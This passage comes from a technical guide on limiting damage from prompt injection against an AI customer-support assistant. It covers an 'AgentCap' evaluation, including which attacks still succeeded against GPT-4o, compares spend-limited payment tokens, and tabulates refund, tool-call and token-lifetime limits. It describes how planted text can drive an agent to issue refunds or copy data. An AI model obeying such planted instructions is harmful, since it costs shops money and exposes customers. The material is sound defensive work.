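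The reductions in successful attacks are far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences in completed tasks could be, because each figure comes from a single run. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the system for future work. With GPT-4o, the attacks that still succeeded either targeted only the text of the reply or used arguments and sources that the policy didn't cover.

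AgentCap adds very little delay. Issuing a token takes about 67 microseconds, verifying one takes about 80, and checking a chain of three delegations takes about 151. Writing the policy is probably the larger burden. An automatic check of a customer-service policy showed that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the prerequisites for that action conflicted with another rule.

### Payment tokens with built-in limits

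Payment companies have started to offer tokens that limit spending. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which a shopping agent gives to a seller in place of the buyer's card number. The agent sets a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time, restricts the token to one seller, and can revoke it at any time. The example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10 and lasts 24 hours.

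OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* defines a similar arrangement for purchases in ChatGPT, and Stripe's token was the first compatible version of it.

| | AgentCap's money-transfer token | Stripe's shared payment token | OpenAI's delegated payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid for | One agent, session and action | One seller, and optionally one cart | One merchant and checkout |
| Maximum amount | None | Set by the agent | The checkout total |
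| Expiry | 30 seconds | Set by the agent | Set for each payment |
| Ends early if | The call is complete or access is revoked | The amount runs out or the agent revokes it | The merchant has used it |

The payment company enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent's software has a bug. But they apply only to purchases. Stripe treats refunds of those purchases like any other refunds, so the shop still needs its own refund budgets.

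### Values for the support assistant

These values are starting points. The shop should compare them with its log and set each limit slightly above what ordinary conversations need. There is no limit on web fetches because this assistant has no web tools.

| Limit or lifetime | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per question | 20 | Most questions need two or three, so 20 suggests a loop |
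| Calls per conversation | 100 | Planted text stays in the conversation after a question ends |
| Reads of one document | 5 per conversation | The text is already in the conversation after the first read |
| Report results | 50 rows and 50 kilobytes | Enough for one customer's orders, too little for bulk copying |
| Report running time | 5 seconds | A lookup for one customer should take far less |
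| One refund without a manager | $50 | Covers most late or damaged orders |
| Refunds per conversation | 3, and $100 in total | Stops a series of small refunds |
| Refunds per clerk per day | $500 | Bounds the loss if many letters contain planted text |
| Refunds for the whole shop per day | $2,000, with an alert at $1,000 | Bounds an attack on several clerks and gives a manager time to respond |
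| Document and report identifiers | 30 minutes idle, 2 hours at most | The clerk may need them throughout a case |
| Payment identifiers | 15 minutes, fixed | They can move money |
| Time to start an approved refund | 5 minutes | The clerk's decision should still be current (the record stays much longer, to catch repeated calls) |
| Request waiting for a manager | 24 hours | The manager may answer the next day, and the server checks everything again |
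| Signed link for the clerk's browser | 60 seconds | Long enough for one download to start |
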